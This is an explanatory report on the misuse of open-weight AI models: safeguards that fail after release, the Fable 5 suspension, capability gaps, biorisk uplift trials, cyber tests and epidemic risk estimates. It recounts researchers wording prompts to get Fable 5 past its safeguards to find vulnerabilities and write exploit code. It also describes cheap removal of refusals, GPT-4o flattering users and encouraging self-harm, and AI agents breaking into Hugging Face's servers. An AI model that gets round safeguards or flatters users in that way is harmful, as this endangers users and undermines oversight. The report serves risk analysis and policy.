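# Policing the misuse of open-weight AI models: who might attempt mass harm, how they could be found, and what AI-assisted law enforcement can and cannot do

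## What are open-weight models, and what control do their developers lose?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical values set in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. A closed-weight model stays on machines that its developer or a chosen partner controls, and users reach it only through a service. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model. The Chinese model families Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM are among the leading open ones.

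The difference matters to the police because a company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said it had banned and reported accounts that misused its models. If those people had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen what they did. This raises the questions of whether open models let more people attempt mass harm, and where the authorities could still find those people.

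A model's weights are billions of numbers stored in a file. In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), George Balston of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, describes the file as very expensive to produce, trivial to copy and impossible to recall. "Open source" is a common but loose term for open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and training process, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it.

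People can use an open model through an inference provider or host it themselves. An inference provider runs the model on machines it owns or rents and sells access, much as the developer of a closed model does. A user who self-hosts runs the model on machines they own or rent, and depends on few other parties beyond the hardware supplier. The same model can be available both ways. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, sells access to the model through its own service and has also published the weights.

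### Which controls survive publication

The developer of a closed model has several ways to limit misuse. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to screen each prompt and answer. It can check who its customers are, keep records of what they do, and ban them. When someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix them for every user at once. As a last resort, it can switch the model off.

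Training builds refusals into a model's weights, so they remain when the weights are released. Further training can remove them at little cost, so they mainly hold back people who do not try very hard. Classifiers are separate from the model. A developer can publish one with the weights and an inference provider can run it, but nothing compels the provider to do so, and a self-hosting user can leave it out. Identity checks, records and bans are left to the inference provider, and there are none if no provider is involved.

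The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do this for every copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that removing a model from download sites can slow its spread, though this does not affect copies people already have.

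The most durable safeguard comes before release, when a developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns much about, say, biological threats. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge then has to add it. In joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at withstanding hostile retraining as defences added afterwards. Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work, and they leave open whether it can work at all where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, as in hacking and computer defence.

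Licences do little to prevent misuse, because someone planning a mass killing is unlikely to worry about breaching one. Kimi K3's licence permits use, modification and distribution, and TechInformed reports that its main conditions apply to businesses that sell the model as a service or pass certain user or revenue thresholds.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The developer of a closed model can cut off every user after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026 in response to a US government order. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a small group of cyber-defence partners could use. On 12 June the government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from both. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers and that the order covered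 foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had worded prompts in a way that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It also trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

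The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate with it on protocols for future models. Sobhan also reported that the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions.

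With an open-weight model, almost every step of this would have failed. Three days is enough time for copies of the weights to spread, and an order to the developer would not have affected those copies. The developer also could not have forced a new classifier onto machines it did not run.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models at any time, known as the frontier, have mostly been closed. How long open models take to catch up depends a good deal on the measure used.

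Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests). This criterion is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. The lag would have been six months if the researchers had required a higher score outright. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

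Four months may be too low for other reasons as well. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and that the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares private and public benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its data as imperfect.

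*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the British government's AISI, estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence, since it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

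In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 now the leading open model. That is at the top of AISI's earlier range, so the narrowing that AISI reported may not have continued, although the two organisations use different tests. AISI had cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

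Estimates differ even for a single model. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a general set of benchmarks, while AISI put it five months behind on the short cyber tasks.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding, the building of the parts of websites that users see. But according to CBS News, K3's developer, Moonshot, says the model still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3's skill at hacking is less certain, because CAISI based its preliminary estimate on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

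Together, these estimates suggest that open models trail the best closed models by about four to eight months. The lag gives defenders some time to prepare, but open models can still do roughly what the best closed model did half a year ago, with safeguards that users can remove. The cyber figures also don't measure the lag in biology or chemistry, and AISI warns against inferring it from them.

### What it costs to run one

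Self-hosting a frontier model is expensive. RUSI estimates that the hardware for Kimi K3, eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or the equivalent, would cost roughly £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. These figures are based on vendors' price pages and are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. Tse and colleagues argue that, because the largest models require this kind of spending as well as expertise, the added risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced their framework jointly with Z.AI, which makes the GLM models and so has a stake in the conclusion.

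The argument is sound for anyone who needs the model for months. It is weaker for short use, since the monthly rent works out at little more than £1,000 a day. People who are content to go through a provider pay far less, so most of the expense of self-hosting comes from avoiding one. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run of its network test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models it tested them against.

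Small open models avoid much of that expense. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. The name indicates 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), about a hundredth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Models of this size are weaker than frontier models, but they are improving too. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. That estimate is now more than a year old, and the capability jumps of 2026 may have lengthened the lag. If it still holds, a model comparable to Fable 5 would run on a home computer by the middle of 2027.

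### Benefits, and the terms for measuring risk

Bodies that worry about open models also acknowledge their advantages. Researchers who study how a model works inside often need its weights, which a closed service does not give them. A hospital or ministry can run an open model on its own premises without sending data to anyone.

Open-weight models also help with defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face used open models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on closed models had wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack, according to CBS News. Open models also reduce dependence on a few firms and on the government that has power over them. Sobhan reported that during the Fable 5 affair, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

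In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not join them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make this harder. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

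Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to attempt harm on the scale of mass casualties or the failure of vital services. Scams and ordinary data theft fall well short of it. Uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools available to them. If someone would succeed one time in a hundred with textbooks and a search engine, and three times in a hundred with a model, the uplift is two percentage points, regardless of how fluent the model's answers are.

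Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to existing risk. Anthropic relied on this idea in the Fable 5 dispute. Its staff gave the task in Amazon's report to less capable models, and every one they tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. One was Kimi K2.7, from a family whose earlier versions Moonshot had released as open weights. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but if the results are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

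The same reasoning can mislead when developers apply it release after release. A new open model will usually look like a small step beyond the last one, but over a few years many small steps can greatly increase what the public can do. Since nobody can take an open model back, each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

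## How much do these models help someone who wants to cause mass harm?

Leading AI models outscore experts on written tests of practical biology. In the largest laboratory trial so far, however, novices who used such models finished the work about as rarely as novices who had only the internet. Much of the dispute over AI and biological weapons is about which of these results better predicts what an attacker could do.

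Researchers can estimate uplift by testing what a model knows, or by comparing people given the model with people who work without it. With an open-weight model, they can also remove the safeguards before testing, as an attacker might. Most of this work concerns biology, because a contagious pathogen could kill people far from where it was released. On chemical weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons judged in March 2026 that AI could speed up some research and create new security problems, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026).

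### Tests of what models know

A widely used test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), asks about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists developed the questions, which exclude openly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer presents a new language model, says the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. On the 107 that need only text, human experts scored 21.1%, and the developer places Beam among the best-performing models. The questions are so hard that a model can beat the experts and still get most of its answers wrong.

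Open models do almost as well as closed ones on at least one test of practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological threats, which OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models of either type were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

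Such tests are weak evidence of whether a model would help a beginner, because the questions come from experts and use technical terms. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong or incomplete. They tested this by putting novices in a laboratory.

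### A laboratory trial with novices

Most earlier studies with human participants were about planning on paper. In one, RAND, an American policy research organisation, found that the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. The few studies of laboratory work were small or short.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, and everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. The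 staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They were given a goal but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible both with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

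The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as people without it, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. AI may still have slightly hindered people, and it is unlikely to have tripled their chance of success.

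People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers counted everyone, but was significant among those who attended nearly all the sessions.

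An industry body of AI developers helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design. The result is less reassuring than the main figure suggests, because participants who got further in eight weeks might have finished with more time. But the trial was easier than a real attempt, since participants did not have to find a laboratory or buy anything, and they did the tasks separately instead of linking them into one project.

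The trial tested only closed models from mid-2025. If open models lag closed ones by four to eight months in biology too, which nobody has shown, they had caught up with the trial's models by late 2025 or early 2026. The trial would then be a rough guide to how much an open model could help a novice at that time. It is a poorer guide to newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and no trial of comparable size has tested the models of 2026.

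The trial also leaves open how much AI helps people who already have training. A biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, so the uplift could be larger than for a novice, although a biologist also needs less help. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might assist "moderately-resourced state programs" in developing weapons of mass destruction. This is not a measurement of how much the model would help them.

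### Open models without their safeguards

Researchers have cheaply removed the safeguards from open models, so tests of a model as released can understate how much it would help an attacker. Developers rarely test models with their safeguards removed. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

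OpenAI did run such a test on gpt-oss, described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, which it published with the model in August 2025. The company trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. For biology, it used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles in which the solver has to break into a system. It then compared the altered models with other open and closed ones. The altered models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below the "High" risk level in its own safety policy.

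This gave some reassurance at the time, though OpenAI was assessing its own product. According to Zhang, the company also concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a much later model than o3.

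More recently, RAND tested several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview published by RAND that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She thought many capable actors could get a highly capable open model and remove its safeguards. She did not name the models or give scores, so it is unclear from her account how large the remaining gap is or whether removing the safeguards made the answers worse. In her view, getting information is one small step on the long path to a weapon.

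Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that AI was advancing very fast in biology but had not crossed most of the dangerous thresholds (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). According to La Nouvelle Tribune, a Crimson Flare report warns that altered open models could give malicious users easier access to sensitive knowledge, but it does not establish that an inexperienced person could make a working weapon with AI alone.

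As part of the US government's evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI asked the model sensitive biology questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured how readily the model answered rather than what it could do. GLM-5.2 answered much more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not test versions with the safeguards removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

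Many users would not need to remove a model's safeguards, because open models often answer dangerous questions as released. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous biological prompts, while the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. Tests of this type usually involve little effort to get past a refusal. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* studied 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and asked each question once, with no follow-up. It too calls its figures a lower bound.

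### Does filtering the training data work better?

Filtering held up much better than later defences in AISI's joint experiments, but how well it works depends on what the developer filters out. Casper and colleagues find that filtering tends to produce a durable safeguard when it removes material on an entire scientific or engineering field, but not when it targets a narrow scientific topic or general tendencies such as toxic language. The failed attempt on gpt-oss suggests that details of the method also matter, but developers publish so little about how much data they remove that comparison is difficult.

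One method of filtering training data took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, so computing power need not be an obstacle. The method also discarded many harmless documents. That loss could be acceptable in a general-purpose model, but a developer who sells a model to biologists may want to keep those documents. Casper and colleagues also say that larger models might need more extensive filtering, or might work out dangerous information from the harmless data that remains.

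Newer systems may also weaken filtering because a model that can search the web does not have to remember everything it uses. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped to fund the laboratory trial, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that AI agents (models that can take actions and use other software) might help people restore capabilities that developers had filtered out. It presented this as a possibility, not as something researchers had observed. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) did find that agents could make a start on using specialised biological software, which might reduce the expertise needed to use it.

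Filtering therefore looks like the better safeguard in biology, mainly against people who lack the expertise to fill the gaps it leaves. It does little good if another developer publishes an equally capable model without filtering, since an attacker can choose that one.

### Do skill and materials matter more than information?

Sceptics of the threat argue that a lack of information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs equipment, materials, practical skill and often other people, and a downloaded model provides none of these. Much of the debate is about tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and is normally learned through practice or from a teacher. If laboratory work depends heavily on it, even correct written advice will be of limited help.

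*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research on language models and on AI tools for biological design. It found much of that research speculative or weak in its methods, and concluded that the systems available at the time did not pose an immediate risk.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier, because a model can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They judged the answers accurate and concluded that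 models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

The bomber shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult skills. But his is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how many people in his position would fail. Making explosives also differs from working with viruses. The conversations show that models could give good instructions, but not that a beginner could follow them. When Hong and colleagues gave beginners newer models, about one in 20 completed the core tasks, even with a laboratory and eight weeks of paid time.

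But the trial does not fully support the tacit-knowledge argument either. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because it takes sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA or producing the virus. Part of the problem in the DNA task was bad information from the models, which often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could correct this, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make fewer such errors.

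Practical demonstration still seems to have mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and the AI group rated the models as less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. Inexperience with AI may partly explain these results, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The trial may therefore have underestimated what more practised users could achieve.

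Materials and organisation are a stronger obstacle than tacit knowledge. Someone can learn from a model what an attack would involve, but they still have to obtain supplies, get access to equipment and do the work without attracting attention. Guerra describes technical, operational and motivational barriers from acquiring materials to releasing a weapon. Some of those steps involve other people or companies, including makers of synthetic DNA, who may notice something wrong.

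Nobody can safely test that whole path, and Guerra acknowledges that this makes the overall risk very hard to measure. The trial suggests that mid-2025 models helped novices modestly with individual laboratory tasks. It does not show how that help would affect the chance of a successful attack, since a failure at any stage can be enough to stop one. It also gives no reason to expect the help to stay modest, because the models themselves made some of the errors that held people back.

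### Hacking

The laboratory trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps hackers, because hacking needs no laboratory and an AI agent can carry out much of an attack itself. Tests of hacking usually measure what a model can do on its own. They do not compare people who have the model with people who use other tools, so uplift has to be inferred from the model's capability.

The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and scores how far it gets in turning them into attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, in any of 41 cases, while the most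 capable closed models reached it in about 20.

The agencies also had K3 attempt the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had told it to and given it a way in.

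A real network would be harder to attack in some respects, because the simulation had a route to the target deliberately built in and no penalty for triggering an alarm. But AI agents have broken into real systems, including Hugging Face's, according to CBS News. That break-in does not show that an open model could have done the same.

Open models' safeguards do little to prevent their use in developing exploits. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits. K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting such work. Refusing all such requests would block legitimate security testing, and filtering has the same problem.

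It is much less clear that hacking with an open model could cause a catastrophe. Most intrusions into small companies would be far from catastrophic, however costly. To cause mass casualties, an attacker would probably have to disrupt a service such as hospital care, power or water so badly that people died before operators could restore it. The government tests of K3 and GLM-5.2 did not measure whether a model could do this. Success on a simulated office network is only weak evidence that it could, and a skilled person might still manage it with a model that failed to finish the simulation.

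Open models can also increase the total harm by letting more people carry out attacks, or letting the same people carry out more of them, even if no single attack is catastrophic. Zhang argues that attackers have an advantage because they need only one successful exploit, while defenders have to protect every way in. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Defenders can use open models to find flaws too, but this helps only if someone fixes them.

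The cyber evidence will also soon be out of date. The best closed models were already far more reliable than K3 when the governments tested it. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one could match those results by early 2027 and complete a full attack on the simulated network in more than half of its attempts.

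## How many people might try, and how much would that number grow?

Very few people have tried to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon, and most of them lacked the skill. Published estimates put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at a fraction of 1% a year. They suggest this chance would rise several-fold if AI made it much easier to produce a virus, but the figures are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

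Estimates of this risk multiply four numbers: how many people have the education and money to make an attempt, what share of them try in a given year, what share of those attempts would succeed if nobody intervened, and what share nobody stops. Doubling any of these doubles the risk. If one share is very low, usually the share who try, the risk can stay small even when millions of people have the means.

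### GovAI's estimate for lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that a lone attacker makes a virus and causes an epidemic. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit organisation that studies AI governance. By a lone attacker he means one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His calculation multiplies six parameters:

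- Actors: the number of people with a given level of education who could afford the equipment, which costs roughly $10,000 to $100,000.
- Laboratory success: the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, with no police to worry about.
- Operational success: the share of those who would also manage it in the real world, where they have to get materials, set up a laboratory, avoid detection and release the virus.
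- Radicalisation: the share who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make such a weapon.
- Escalation: the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people.
- Deaths: the average toll if it does.

Righetti worked through these parameters for the present and for a hypothetical future. In the future case, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months, and helps them write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. That is a far larger gain than the laboratory trial with novices found.

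| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people with the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, present | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a year, present | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
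| Would try in a year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Righetti's summary tables label the fourth row as the share "caught or stopped", but he uses it in his text and arithmetic as the share who succeed. For each of the three groups, he put the chance of escalation at 20% and the average toll at 2.5 million deaths.

He then ran simulations that drew each parameter from a range. With AI, the number of people able to make and use a virus rose from 89,000 to 981,000, the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% interval for the annual chance is 0.02% to 1.4% at present and 0.15% to nearly 13% with AI. In another scenario, AI or other tools also help to find new viruses that could cause an epidemic. The chance then rises to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because he assumed such viruses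 would kill more people.

In the first AI scenario, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that are less inclined to try. Multiplying the table's central values attributes about 70% of expected attacks to biology PhDs at present and less than 20% with AI, while the share from science and engineering graduates rises from under a quarter to over 60%. Many of the specialists work in laboratories where colleagues might notice something odd, but there is no similar way to monitor 20 million graduates.

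By the same arithmetic, nearly half of the increase comes from the assumption that twice as many non-specialists would try if AI improved their chances. Righetti also varied ability and intent separately for the graduates. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only their laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only the rate at which they try, to one in a million. Expected deaths exceeded 100,000 when he raised both.

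Lack of persistence is one reason why so few succeed. Righetti estimates that about a third of the people who would spend a month on such a project would keep going for three months, and 8% for a year. In a survey he drew on, the median respondent put a science graduate's chance of making the virus at 0.8% after three months of work and 7% after a year. Most successes therefore come from the small minority who persist. AI would add many more successful attackers only if it helped people who give up after three to six months to succeed within that time. Shorter projects would also leave less time for anyone to notice them.

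### How solid are these figures?

The share of people who would try is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Righetti found about two cases in 30 years in which someone with a science degree pursued a biological agent and might have switched to one that spreads. This gives about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Comparing epidemic terrorism with publicly known plots to assassinate American presidents gives a rate about ten times higher. Many of the forecasters he surveyed gave even higher rates, though he thought some had misread the question.

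Official records probably miss some attempts, because the police do not publicise every plot they stop and some plotters give up. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it.

Applying his rates to everyone in the table gives an estimate of two or three attempts a year worldwide now and about five with AI, most of them by people with almost no chance of success.

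Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the estimate. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% without AI to 0.6% with it, and their expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Their agreement with the estimate is weaker support because they had read Righetti's draft before answering, and some of their individual ranges did not overlap.

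The headline death tolls are medians of the simulations, so they may understate the expected toll, which is a mean. A few terrible outcomes can pull the mean far above the median. If the simulated tolls follow a log-normal distribution, which is common when uncertain quantities are multiplied, the range Righetti reports for the AI scenario implies a mean of roughly 60,000 deaths a year, compared with the median of 14,000.

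### How many more plots would the authorities have to stop?

If AI makes attempts more likely to succeed, the authorities have to stop a larger share of them to keep the risk where it was. Let N be the number of serious attempts a year, s the share that would succeed if nobody intervened, and i the interdiction rate, the share that authorities stop before harm is done. The expected number of successful attacks a year is:

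N × s × (1 − i)

Suppose, for illustration, that five people a year make a serious attempt, 0.5% of them would succeed if not stopped, and the authorities stop half. That gives 5 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0125 successful attacks a year, or one every 80 years on average. If a new AI model raised the success rate to 5%, with the same number of attempts and the same police work, there would be one every eight years on average.

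To hold the risk constant when success rises k-fold, the new interdiction rate i′ has to satisfy:

k × s × (1 − i′) = s × (1 − i), so 1 − i′ = (1 − i) / k

To offset a k-fold rise in the success rate, the share of attempts that escape the authorities has to fall k-fold. In the example k is 10, so that share must fall from 50% to 5%, which means stopping 95% of plots. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, the authorities would have to stop 97.5%. If success rose only 1.4-fold, the central estimate for a typical single task in the laboratory trial, stopping 64% would be enough.

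The rule assumes that the police are equally likely to catch competent and incompetent plotters. They probably aren't, because the mistakes that ruin a plot also tend to expose it. If the police stopped 95 of 100 attempts, but the five they missed were the only ones that would have worked, their interdiction rate would be 95% but they wouldn't have prevented any successful attacks. The rate that matters is the share of otherwise successful attempts that they stop, and nobody knows it. Righetti makes a similar adjustment because people who can make a virus are probably better than average at everything else an attack requires.

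Besides better policing, measures that make plots less likely to succeed can keep the risk down. In the formula, halving the success rate reduces the risk as much as halving the share of plots that escape. If AI makes one step of a plot easier, making another step harder can cancel out the gain, even if police make no more arrests.

### What experts and forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked a broader question than GovAI did. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk in 2028 of any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers.

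Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would then put the risk at 1.5%. But the experts may have assumed that a model with such a score would greatly help novices, and the laboratory trial with leading models from the same year found no such effect.

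The answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. That is lower than the estimate for AI doing well on a test, even though enabling so many people to make the virus would be far more dangerous. The survey is better evidence that experts expect the risk to rise several-fold than of how much each capability would add.

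The experts thought that two safeguards together would bring the 1.25% down to 0.4%, close to the starting point. The first would require frontier models to stay closed and be protected against jailbreaking (getting a model to answer despite its safeguards). The second would legally require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. If an equally capable open-weight model is available, the first safeguard has already failed, so the 0.4% estimate doesn't apply. The estimate also doesn't show what screening alone would achieve, because it assumes both safeguards.

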